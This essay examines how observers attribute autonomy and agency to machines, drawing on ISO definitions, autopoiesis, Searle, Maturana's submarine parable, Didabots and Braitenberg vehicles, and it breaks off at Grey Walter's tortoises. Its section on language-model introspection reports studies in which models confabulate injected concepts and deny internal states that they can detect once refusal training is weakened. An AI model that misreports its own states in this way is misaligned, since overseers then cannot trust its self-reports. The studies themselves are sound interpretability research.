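# Attributing autonomy to machines: what depends on the observer and what belongs to the system

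## What it means to call a machine autonomous

Autonomy, from the Greek words for self and law, means self-government. Engineers call machines autonomous if they work without an operator. Some biologists apply the term to organisms that build and maintain themselves, and philosophers apply it to people who decide for themselves how to live. Anyone who calls a machine autonomous is judging it from outside, using one of these concepts. Researchers who study such judgements ask how much they depend on the machine and how much on the person judging.

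A robot vacuum cleaner starts when its owner presses a button and leaves the house. It drives across the floor, turns at the walls, goes round the table legs and returns to its charging station when the battery runs low. An engineer can call it autonomous under the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021), which defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The vacuum cleaner meets this definition because it senses the walls and its battery charge, responds to both, and needs nobody's help while it cleans.

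A biologist who follows Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela would deny that the same machine is autonomous. In the 1970s, Maturana and Varela described living things as systems that produce themselves. A factory made the machine's wheels, brushes and battery, and nothing the machine does produces or repairs them. The vacuum cleaner also stays intact when it is switched off, whereas a cell falls apart if its chemistry stops for good. The engineer and the biologist could agree on every fact about the machine and still give opposite answers, because they are asking about different properties.

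### Kinds of autonomy, and agency

Engineers are concerned with operational autonomy, which means doing a task without human intervention during the task. It comes in degrees. *Service robots*, a page on which the International Federation of Robotics explains what its statistics cover, includes robots ranging from those operated entirely by remote control to those that work with no active human intervention. A draft of ISO's robotics vocabulary adds that one can evaluate a machine's degree of autonomy for a particular application by the quality of its decisions and by its independence.

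This property is easy to have. In *Autonomy*, a review of how artificial life researchers use the word, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) object that many artificial agents and all organisms meet the requirement almost trivially. Even a machine whose designer fixed every movement in advance can have it.

In biology, a system has constitutive autonomy when it is a network of processes that produce and maintain one another and so keep the system in existence. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) defines this precisely by two conditions. Operational closure means that every process in the network depends on at least one other process in the network, though it may also need outside conditions, such as food. Precariousness means that each process would tend to run down if it were isolated from the network in otherwise equal physical circumstances. A living cell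 meets both conditions because its reactions make the membrane, the membrane holds the reactants together, and neither lasts long without the other.

The vacuum cleaner comes somewhat close to this, since driving drains its battery and also takes it to the station to recharge. But Di Paolo and Iizuka think calling a robot "autonomous" because it recharges itself is a loose use of the word. A designer set up the loop, and running it does not regenerate the machine itself. They leave open the possibility that something other than a living body could qualify as autonomous. Varela held that a system either produces itself or does not, with nothing in between, though Froese and colleagues also cite authors who treat constitutive autonomy as a matter of degree.

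Philosophers who write about persons use "autonomy" to mean self-government. Kant understood this as self-legislation, in which a moral agent must determine the principles of her actions from within. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classes this concept as strong autonomy and the engineer's concept as weak autonomy. A weakly autonomous system chooses the means to a goal that somebody gave it, while a strongly autonomous one can also define its own goals and values and revise the standards by which it evaluates them.

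Accounts of self-government differ in what they require. Procedural accounts require only that a person came to her values in the right way, while substantive accounts, as *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) explains, also require that her values be the right ones. The hierarchical accounts that *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) examines focus on second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. On such an account, an addict who craves a drug but wishes she did not crave it is not fully self-governing. The vacuum cleaner is not self-governing in any of these senses. The answer is less clear for AI systems that can argue in words. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a system without sentience would exercise rational autonomy if it had ends that it could articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds.

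Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal by its own action. Writers on AI often merge it with autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the two words almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency that its experimental scenarios vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates them, treating approval-seeking as a matter of autonomy and the ability to alter an environment with tools as a matter of agency. Under this distinction, a program that runs unsupervised in the background and only calculates may have high operational autonomy but little agency. A program that can edit files and send messages, but asks its user before each step, has more agency and less operational autonomy.

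Agency also differs from constitutive autonomy, because a system can maintain itself and still do nothing in a given exchange with its surroundings. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to be constitutively autonomous, to be the active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and to regulate those interactions by norms that arise from its own self-maintenance. A cell undergoing passive osmosis maintains itself but is not the active source of the exchange. A person with a Parkinsonian tremor is the source of the movement but does not regulate it by any norm of her own. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. The vacuum cleaner does not maintain itself, so it is not an agent by this strict standard, though it may well be one on the broader definition, which does not require self-maintenance. Agency differs from self-government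 too, since a reluctant addict who goes to great lengths to get her drug has plenty of agency but too little autonomy.

### Ascribing autonomy and being autonomous

An ascription is an observer's judgement that a system has a property such as autonomy, whether or not the system has it. Human judgement is fallible, so Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, distinguish the subjective ascription of autonomy to a thing from the thing actually being autonomous.

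People can be wrong about whether a machine is autonomous, so its autonomy must be distinct from their judgement of it. Suppose a visitor watches the vacuum cleaner go round a chair and calls it autonomous, while the owner's son steers it by phone from the next room. She has ascribed operational autonomy to a machine that has none on this run, and she will withdraw the judgement when she hears about the phone. If being autonomous were only a matter of being judged so, her judgement would have been correct and she would have no reason to withdraw it. People also make the opposite mistake, when they suspect a hidden operator and there is none.

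Some people suspect that the difference is an illusion, and that autonomy will vanish on closer inspection. Di Paolo and Iizuka reconstruct the reasoning as follows. An autonomous system would have to set its own laws, but unless we believe in mysteries, every system follows only the laws of physics. So no system sets its own laws, and talk of autonomy is a convenient shorthand. They answer that the argument takes "law" too absolutely and ignores how physical processes can organise themselves and form constraints. A cell's membrane, for example, breaks no law of physics, yet it affects which molecules enter the cell that made it. The argument also applies less widely than it seems to, since operational autonomy requires the absence of an operator rather than self-made laws. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) raises the corresponding doubt about agency, which may be an essential characteristic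 of certain systems or only something we ascribe to them.

As constructivists, Rohde and Stewart hold that a scientist's concepts and distinctions shape whatever the scientist finds, and they take seriously Maturana's remark that "everything said is said by an observer". If he is right, the judgement that a thing really is autonomous is also an observer's judgement, and it becomes unclear how to separate mere ascriptions from recognitions of fact. Rohde and Stewart conclude that the distinction cannot hold in its strict sense. They still keep it, because it has often helped to clarify matters, and try to give it a new basis in what they call fortified ascription, which draws on a tested hypothesis about the mechanism behind the behaviour.

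### Three meanings of "observer-dependent"

The term "observer-dependent" is ambiguous, and this ambiguity can make Maturana's remark seem to imply that autonomy exists only in the observer's mind.

Every judgement is observer-dependent, because somebody makes it from a particular viewpoint and with a particular set of concepts. This is true even of the judgement that the earth attracts the moon.

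A property can be observer-dependent because it is relative to a frame, as velocity is. A passenger sitting on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and zero relative to the carriage. Both figures are true whether or not anyone observes them, but she has no single velocity independent of a frame. The vacuum cleaner's operational autonomy is similarly relative to a task. It is autonomous for cleaning the floor once, but not for keeping the floor clean all month if a person has to empty the bin. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar claim about agency, where the frame fixes, among other things, the system's boundary and the standard for pursuing a goal.

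Lastly, a property can be observer-dependent because it exists only as long as people treat it as existing. The standard example is money, and the standard account is the American philosopher John Searle's. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) says that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only if people think it is money and intend it to be, and that its physics and chemistry do not make it one.

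To sort such cases, Searle distinguishes features that exist independently of us, such as mass or photosynthesis, from features that depend on us for their existence, such as being money. He calls the first kind intrinsic, or observer-independent, and the second observer-relative. His rough test is whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The test needs care with machines. Vacuum cleaners would not exist without people, but that is because people build them. Once the machine is running, its sensors control its motors whatever anyone thinks of it.

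Searle's other distinction is between an epistemic and an ontological sense of "objective" and "subjective". In the epistemic sense, the words apply to claims. A claim is epistemically objective if one can settle its truth independently of anybody's attitudes. In the ontological sense, they apply to what exists. Mountains are ontologically objective, while pains are ontologically subjective because they exist only when someone feels them.

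The two distinctions combine in several ways:

- A mountain is ontologically objective and observer-independent, and claims about its height are epistemically objective.
- "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is epistemically subjective, although both painters existed as surely as any mountain.
- A pain is ontologically subjective and yet observer-independent, since it does not hurt any less when other people fail to believe in it.
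- A twenty-dollar bill is observer-relative as money, and the claim that it is a twenty-dollar bill is still epistemically objective. Anyone who takes it for a ten is wrong.

People's attitudes make something money, but whether it is money is still a matter of fact, and an individual can be wrong about it. So even if a machine's autonomy depends on observers in the same way, it does not follow that every opinion about it is equally good.

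Observers make all the judgements about autonomy, but that does not show that autonomy, like money, needs people's acceptance in order to exist. Only an observer can assert that the earth attracts the moon, but the earth was attracting the moon before there were any observers. A constructivist will reply that this, too, is something an observer says. That is true, but it is equally true of claims about money and autonomy, so it doesn't help us decide whether autonomy is more like gravity or more like money.

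A better test is to ask whether something would still be true if everyone believed otherwise. Twenty-dollar bills would stop being money if people everywhere stopped treating them as money, but the boy steering the vacuum cleaner by phone would still be steering it even if everyone thought it was operating by itself.

Some ingredients of autonomy may still depend on observers, as money does. Searle holds that all functions are observer-relative. On his account, we say that the heart's function is to pump blood because we value life and survival, and if we valued death above all else, we would call the heart dysfunctional. He admits that many people disagree, and Barandiaran and colleagues must be among them, since they derive an organism's norms from what it has to do to keep existing. On either view, though, people determine that the vacuum cleaner's movements count as cleaning and that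 cleaning is its intended task.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) goes further in this direction by defining an agent as autonomous when no principal (a person or other agent that delegates to it) retains authority over its behaviour. Whether the agent can manage without help is irrelevant to this definition. If authority means a legal or social right, it exists because people accept it, as property does, and the same would be true of autonomy in this sense. That consequence comes from the definition and does not apply to the cell's upkeep or to the boy with the phone.

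We therefore have to settle which meaning of "observer-dependent" applies for each concept of autonomy and each machine. This is easy with the vacuum cleaner, because the observer supplies the task, the period and the line between the machine and the rest of the household, and a look into the next room could show that the ascription is wrong. In harder cases, nobody knows beforehand where to look, and it remains open what the observer contributes to the ascription and what would show that it is wrong.

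## The submarine pilot: why an observer cannot take the system's standpoint

In *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), Maturana and Varela tell a parable about a man who has spent his whole life inside a submarine. He steers it expertly by pulling levers according to meter readings. One day, someone on the shore watches the submarine pass through a reef and admires the pilot's skill in avoiding the obstacles. The pilot would not understand the compliment because, as Rohde and Stewart retell the story in *Ascriptional and ‘genuine’ autonomy*, he does not know what a reef is, or an obstacle, or even a submarine.

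*Biology of Language* (Maturana, 1978) tells an earlier version about an aeroplane. A pilot lands by instruments in heavy fog, and his wife and friends praise the landing. Surprised, he answers that he did not fly or land, but only brought about a particular sequence of readings. Maturana adds that the same events could take place inside the plane without any flight if the surroundings did not match them. A flight simulator would be an example. The word "landing" describes the plane's relation to the ground, and the pilot's friends can see both.

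### "Everything said is said by an observer"

For Maturana, an observer is a human being who can distinguish a thing from its background and describe it to another observer or to himself. His claim that "Everything said is said by an observer" goes beyond the fact that statements need speakers, because he defines a property as a characteristic that somebody specifies by making a distinction. Pointing to a property therefore "always implies an observer".

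Maturana applies this to animals. A biologist can study how an animal's components, such as its neurons, interact, or how the whole animal moves about in its surroundings. He calls these the domains of physiology and behaviour. An observer who watches both can find out which neural events generate which movements, but cannot deduce the movements from the neural events without first having observed the connection. Within the nervous system, one pattern of activity leads to another, and the difference between inside and outside exists only for the observer. People can describe the behaviour by its purpose, but on Maturana's account that purpose plays no part in producing it.

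The Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll had anticipated much of this. He held that every animal lives in its own world, its *Umwelt*, which contains only what the animal can perceive and act on. His best-known example, from 1934, is the female tick. She waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a bare patch and bores in. She will drink any liquid of the right temperature. A walker sees a tick attack a deer, but the tick's world contains only a smell, some hairs and some warmth. Uexküll worked this out from outside, by studying what a tick responds to. He was more hopeful than Maturana and Varela that a biologist could reconstruct another creature's point of view.

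### From two vocabularies to a blurred line

Rohde and Stewart use the parable to question the line between ascribing autonomy to a system and recognising that it is autonomous. Their reasoning can be spelled out in seven steps:

1. The pilot and the person on the shore describe the same passage in different concepts. He thinks of meters and levers, while she thinks of reefs and obstacles.
2. The pilot steers well without her concepts. So a description from outside can fit a system's behaviour perfectly even though the system does not work with the concepts in that description.
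3. A biologist who studies an organism is in the position of the person on the shore. She cannot get inside the organism, and whatever she says about its point of view, she says in her own concepts.
4. The biologist is an organism too. Her concepts come from her own needs, her history and her dealings with the world, as the pilot's come from his meters.
5. The objects and facts she finds therefore do not exist independently of the distinctions that observers make. **This step needs constructivism.**
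6. To separate mere ascriptions from recognitions of fact in the strict sense, she would have to compare her judgements with the system's autonomy as it is apart from any observer. If no facts are independent of observers, she has nothing to compare them with.
7. So the strict line between ascription and fact cannot be kept.

Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, supports extending the argument from the animal to the biologist by pointing out that observers are living systems, so whatever applies to living systems applies to them. A realist can accept this and still reject step 5, because a reef, like the earth's pull on the moon, need not depend on whoever describes it.

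*Distinguishing the Observer*, an essay on Maturana's thought by the philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld, reports that Maturana considers it a matter of emotion whether one explains things with or without objectivity. Maturana does not claim that evidence forces anyone to become a constructivist. Von Glasersfeld himself reached constructivism through Montaigne, Berkeley, Vico and Kant rather than biology, so the disputed step to constructivism does not depend on Maturana's account of the nervous system.

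The warning about the difference in vocabulary is useful even to someone who rejects constructivism. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may say that it "avoids the table", and this may predict its path very well, even if nothing in the machine corresponds to a table. Someone who rejects constructivism can still distinguish strictly between ascription and fact, but it is difficult to tell which a given judgement is. Rohde and Stewart's remedy, fortified ascription, is useful whether or not one accepts constructivism.

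### The bat and the pilot

The parable resembles a more famous argument by Thomas Nagel. "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) argues that a person could know everything about how a bat's sonar works and still not know what perceiving by sonar is like for the bat. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns at most what it would be like for them to behave as a bat does.

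The parable is about concepts, which are easier for an observer to grasp than the experiences in Nagel's argument. The woman on the shore could board the submarine and learn to steer by the meters alone. She would then have the pilot's concepts as well as her own. With a simpler system, a researcher can sometimes work out from the mechanism which differences in its surroundings affect it, even if it has no experiences. Randall Beer did this for the glider, a pattern that moves across the grid of a simulated world.

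Nagel, by contrast, concludes from the limits of our access that there are facts about the bat's experience that human beings may never be able to express or understand. For a constructivist, a fact beyond every observer's concepts makes no sense. So the claim that we cannot take another creature's standpoint does not by itself favour constructivism, since a realist can make it too.

### Objections to the argument

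The oldest objection to the argument is that it refutes itself. If every statement depends on an observer, so does that statement, and so do the claims about nervous systems that Maturana uses to support it. In their preface to Maturana and Varela's *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the series editors note a related puzzle, that the book defines living systems as self-contained unities that refer only to themselves, yet describes them from outside.

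Maturana accepts that his own science is "subject dependent" and makes this his starting point. On his account, a scientific statement is valid for anyone who can carry out the operations that lead to it, and he claims only this kind of validity for his own statements. Von Glasersfeld concedes in *Distinguishing the Observer* that the reasoning is circular. This reply saves constructivism from contradiction, but if Maturana claims only that his view holds up by its own standards, a realist who uses other standards has no reason to adopt it.

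Another objection is that the woman on the shore knows things the pilot cannot. She can see that he has just missed a rock and will hit the next one if a meter sticks. Maturana would answer that the rock affects the submarine's internal workings only through the meters. That may be so, but there is still a fact about whether the submarine is about to hit a rock, and she is in a better position to know it.

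Operational autonomy depends on whether anybody intervenes from outside. Suppose someone on the shore has tapped into the submarine's meters and feeds the pilot false readings, so that he steers wherever she wants. Everything looks normal to him, and he would sincerely but wrongly report that he is steering by himself. An observer can be worse placed than the pilot to find out how he thinks, but better placed to find out who controls the submarine.

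The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to use first-person reports without sharing the first-person standpoint. He called it heterophenomenology and set it out at length in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The researcher records what a subject says, treats it as an account of how things seem to the subject, and leaves open whether it is true, much as a reader can describe the world of a novel without believing in it. The researcher then looks for whatever in the subject explains the report. If the pilot radios that the left needle rose and he pulled the third lever, the researcher writes this down and checks the needle and the lever. A constructivist can fairly object that the researcher must first interpret certain noises as statements, which is again something an observer does. But Dennett promises only a way to learn about the pilot's standpoint from outside it.

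The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas denied that we are always limited to an outside view, like the woman on the shore. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) he argued that only life can know life. A disembodied mathematical mind would see an organism as a pattern that persists while matter flows through it, and would have no reason to call it alive. But we are organisms too, as if the woman on the shore had a submarine of her own. We know from our own bodies what it is to need things and to be concerned about staying alive, so we can recognise the same in other organisms.

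Jonas may well be right about where our concept of life comes from, but it is harder to show that our recognition of life is reliable. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward (2016), who examined his influence on the study of mind, accuse him of anthropomorphism because he attributes concern and desire to even the simplest organisms based on human experience. The worry is greater for machines. Nobody knows from experience what it is like to run on a battery, so whatever authority our bodies give us on questions about life does not extend to the vacuum cleaner.

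### Whether a machine has a standpoint

Because the parable puts a man inside the submarine, it assumes that there is someone whose standpoint the observer could fail to take. Suppose an engineer replaces him with a circuit that connects the meters to the levers and makes the same adjustments he did. The submarine still passes through the reef, but nobody on board has any concepts, and "meter" and "lever" are now the engineer's words. We can still describe which readings affect which movements and call this the machine's standpoint, but an outsider can give that description completely. Uexküll would have refused to call it a standpoint, because he compared an animal to the operator of a machine, never to the machine itself.

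Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, sets a higher standard that he thinks a machine could meet. On his account, an agent with its own frame of reference has an internal causal model that includes itself, other agents and the norms among them. The model is anchored to the agent's own structure and to what it needs to remain viable. The agent uses it to generate and evaluate several possible courses of action before committing to one. Verschure argues that one can measure such an architecture whatever the system is made of. He proposes to disturb the system and check whether a specified internal quantity changes before the behaviour does, a test that a system merely imitating the behaviour would fail. This is a candidate theory, but it gives an outside observer a way to investigate whether a machine has a standpoint.

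### Asking the machine

Large language models produce text by predicting how it continues. Unlike the vacuum cleaner, they can answer questions about themselves. If a model produces the sentence "I weighed both options and decided for myself", it may seem to be reporting from the standpoint that the observer lacks.

The pilot learned his words from his meters, but a language model learned its words from human writing, which is full of people describing their own minds. It is as if the pilot had grown up listening to people on the shore over the radio and could talk fluently about reefs. We therefore need to know whether the model has privileged access to its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the idea with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you say. The paper also describes a model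 that could correctly say whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. This looked like privileged access, but later tests showed that the model's answers followed the style of the text it had just written, which anyone could have read.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to exclude such shortcuts by changing the internal state of Claude models himself. The models are made by his employer, Anthropic. He recorded a model's internal activity when he asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept of dust. He then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.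 A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, named the concept correctly, and, before using the word, said that it noticed something.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded on about 20% of trials, and only when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength and into the best layer of the network. In 100 trials without any injection, the standard versions of the models never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent further details, such as how the thought felt.

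In another experiment, which bears directly on agency, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a real report should. But the answer was false, because Lindsey had written the word, so a report based on a machine's own states can still be wrong about who acted.

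Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, later repeated the injection test on openly available models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. About three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can notice something unusual without knowing what it is, and then make up the content. Similarly, participants in classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares these experiments with findings on language models.

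Training also affects what a model will report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a paper partly by Anthropic researchers, found that weakening a model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised its rate of detecting injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The model had evidently been denying many injections that it could have reported. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable where the model formed its answer. Yet apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, the model did not report the state more often than in matched control trials, although it could be trained to name the state without error. So a model's denial that it is in some state is weak evidence too.

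Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic doubt. Lindsey's trials either contained an injection or were normal, so a model could do well just by noticing something odd. They therefore added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had passed Lindsey's test often called these trials injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could produce the words "my activations were altered" whenever activity crossed a threshold, without monitoring the state as such.

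They do not conclude that models cannot introspect. They think one could probably train a model to tell the two kinds of interference apart. They also could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to those models' internal activity. Newer models have since surpassed the ones in all these experiments, and the most capable models did best in Lindsey's comparison, so the success rates may be out of date.

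The confusion that Singh and colleagues found is a problem for judgements of autonomy. A machine that reports that it acted on its own has to be right about where the influences on it came from, and a model that mistakes an instruction in its prompt for a change to its internal activity is not yet reliable on that point. Even a machine that reported its internal states perfectly could be in the position of the pilot with the false readings, so someone would still have to check the meters.

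## Robots that seem to tidy up: behaviour seen from outside and the rule inside

It is easier to check what happens inside a machine when its builders know everything in it. In the 1990s, the engineer Marinus Maris and the ethologist René te Boekhorst built several such machines at the University of Zurich and named them Didabots, short for "didactic robots". When they set a few loose among scattered Styrofoam cubes, the robots left most of the cubes in heaps, with clear floor in between. To people watching, the robots seemed to be cleaning up, and colleagues nicknamed them the Swiss robots because the Swiss supposedly like cleaning up too.

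Pfeifer and Bongard (2007) report in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* that Dennett said of the robots at a 1995 workshop, "These robots are cleaning up but that's not what they think they are doing!" Dennett was joking, but he accepted the onlookers' description and denied only that the robots thought of their behaviour that way.

### How the heaps form

A Didabot has a motor on each side and two infrared sensors, one at the front left and one at the front right. Each sensor sends out infrared light and measures how much comes back, so nearer objects give stronger readings. The program has two rules. If something stimulates the sensor on one side, the robot turns towards the other side. If nothing stimulates either sensor, it drives straight.

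The heaps depend on where the sensors are placed. The sensors are further apart than the length of a cube, so a cube directly in front of the robot falls between them and stimulates neither. The robot drives straight on, pushing the cube along. Eventually it approaches another cube on one side, say the left. The left sensor responds, the robot turns right, and the cube it was pushing stays behind next to the other one. The robot then drives on until it meets another cube head-on.

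Three or four robots doing this eventually push most of the cubes into two or three clusters and a few against the walls. Maris and te Boekhorst (1996) called this "heap formation through behavioral error" in the title of their paper. The error is that a robot programmed to turn away from obstacles does not turn away from one straight ahead.

This explains how two cubes end up side by side, but a robot can also push a cube out of a heap, so it is less obvious why the heaps grow. Song, Kim and Shell (2012), in *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots*, apply a condition from earlier theoretical work by Kazadi and colleagues. For heaps of *n* objects, let

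g(n) = (number of removals from heaps of size n) / (number of deposits at heaps of size n).

If g(n) falls steadily as n increases, large heaps lose fewer objects for each one they gain than small heaps do. The large heaps then grow while the small ones shrink, until a single heap is left. The Didabots' geometry probably favours large heaps, because a robot that drives up to one usually has a cube on one side and turns away before it can push anything out.

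Song and colleagues measured g(n) with five iRobot Creates and 20 square boxes. One box was too light to press a robot's bumper, but two together were heavy enough. In the simplest version, the robots drove straight and made a random turn whenever something pressed the bumper. Clusters of boxes formed in all three 90-minute trials, but mostly along the walls, because a wall has much the same effect as a very large heap. The researchers then added two movements that prised boxes away from the walls. With two robots using one movement and three using the other, a large cluster formed in the middle in every trial. The researchers tried every way of dividing the five robots between the two movements, and g(n) fell with n in all but one of these divisions.

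Nothing in a Didabot represents a cube, a heap or tidiness. A sensor can give the same reading for a cube, a wall or another robot, and the robot can follow its two rules without any record of where the cubes are or how many stand together. Song and colleagues list six infrared sensors for these robots where Pfeifer and Bongard mention two, but the explanation holds for either number as long as no sensor covers the gap at the front. Song and colleagues also note that Maris and te Boekhorst counted cubes against the wall as "lost". That description depends on an observer who wanted the cubes in heaps, since the robots follow the same rules at walls and heaps.

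### The frame-of-reference problem

In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, Pfeifer and Scheier (1999) discuss how a robot's designer, its observer, the robot itself and its surroundings are related, which they call the frame-of-reference problem. An observer describes the robots as "cleaning up", but the mechanism inside each robot is "turn away from the stimulated side". The heaps come from the robots and the arena together, so to predict them a programmer would need to know the distance between the sensors and the size of the cubes as well as the program.

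Pfeifer and Scheier argue that the observer decides where one piece of behaviour ends and the next begins, so a behaviour the observer picks out need not have a matching part inside the machine. A robot that follows a wall, for example, need not have a module for wall-following. Suppose a friend gets up in a cafeteria and leaves for a class. You could correctly describe this as going to class, as avoiding chairs and heading for the exit, or as moving the left leg and then the right, but it does not follow that your friend's brain has a separate part for each item in your description. They say the same of tasks. Ants carry food to the nest, and "collecting food" is our summary of the effect.

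An observer can also misjudge how complicated the mechanism is. The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the example of an ant on a beach, whose path winds around puddles, pebbles and twigs. The path is complex because the beach is, and the ant may need little more than a rule for turning away from whatever is in its way. Pfeifer and Bongard add that behaviour that looks simple can need a complicated mechanism. Moving your hand in a straight line looks simpler than swinging it around your body, but it takes much more neural control.

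Pfeifer and Bongard object even to saying that the Didabots avoid obstacles, because "obstacle" is an observer's word too. "Sensor" and "stimulation" are also an observer's words, in this case an engineer's, but the engineer's description implies that the robots would turn away from cubes too wide to fit between the sensors and leave them where they were. Someone who knew only that the robots cleaned up would expect them to gather those cubes as well.

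Pfeifer and Scheier also treat autonomy as relative to an observer. In their account, the more one agent knows about another's internal state and how to influence it, the less autonomy the second has relative to the first. Maris could steer a Didabot by holding his hand in front of one sensor, but a visitor who did not know the rule would first have to discover how to do this. Pfeifer and Scheier therefore expect a robot that learns from its own experience to be more autonomous than one with fixed reactions, because other people will know less about its state.

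This makes autonomy relative to a frame of reference, as velocity is. But knowing how something works does not always bring control over it. An astronomer can predict a comet's path centuries ahead but cannot move the comet. Learning the robot's rule also does not change whether anyone is steering it at the moment. The relation Pfeifer and Scheier describe is closer to controllability than to operational autonomy.

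### Why inventing a machine is easier than explaining one

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg built a whole book, *Vehicles* (1984), around imaginary machines of this kind. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of its two rear wheels, with a wire from each sensor to one motor. The wires can run straight back or cross over, and light can make the motor run faster or slower. This gives four machines:

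| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | Where the vehicle turns | Speed near the light | Braitenberg's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Faster | Away from the light | Fast | Fear |
| Crossed | Faster | Towards the light | Fast | Aggression |
| Straight | Slower | Towards the light | Slow | Love |
| Crossed | Slower | Away from the light | Slow | Exploration |

If a lamp stands to the right of a vehicle with crossed wires and motors that speed up in the light, the right sensor receives more light than the left. It therefore drives the left wheel faster, and the vehicle turns right and speeds towards the lamp. An onlooker might well say that the vehicle hates the lamp.

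Braitenberg called the lesson he drew from such machines the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. It is easy to put together a few parts and find out what they do, but much harder to work out what is inside a finished machine by watching it. One reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Two of the four vehicles turn towards a light, and an observer who recorded only their direction could not tell which had crossed wires. Recording their speed as well would let her distinguish these two, but perhaps not other machines she had not thought of. Braitenberg also thought that people who analyse a machine from outside tend to overestimate its complexity. Maris and te Boekhorst had the easier task, since they wrote the Didabots' program and then watched what the robots did. An observer who did not know the program would have to infer it, starting from the heaps.

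### How readily people see purposes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle. Part of the rectangle's outline opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard shapes a short distance between exposures.

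They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, nearly always people, though two described them as birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, who escapes with the one she prefers.

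Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 people to treat the shapes as persons and asked what each was like. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and 33 said the disc entered the house to protect itself or get away from the fight. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards and answered questions about what kind of persons the shapes were. All but two described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill.

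Only the first group shows what people say without prompting, because the instructions or questions for the others already treated the shapes as persons. The agreement in the second group suggests that the movements guide what people see. But the students may have been describing the film as they would a cartoon, without believing that the cardboard wanted anything. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers kept using the original film, so the evidence is less varied than the more than 3,000 citations might suggest.

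There was also a purpose behind the triangles' movements, but it belonged to Heider and Simmel, who moved them by hand and themselves described one scene as a fight. By contrast, nobody moved the Didabots about to act out a clean-up for onlookers to recognise. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movements produced their students' interpretations, and deliberately left aside whether those interpretations were correct. Such an experiment cannot show whether a purpose is really there.

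### The tortoise at the mirror

Even an engineer who knows a machine's circuit can read too much into its behaviour. In 1949 the British neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. They had analogue circuits and no software. A light sensor steered them towards moderate light, and each had a small lamp on its head that went out whenever the sensor received enough light.

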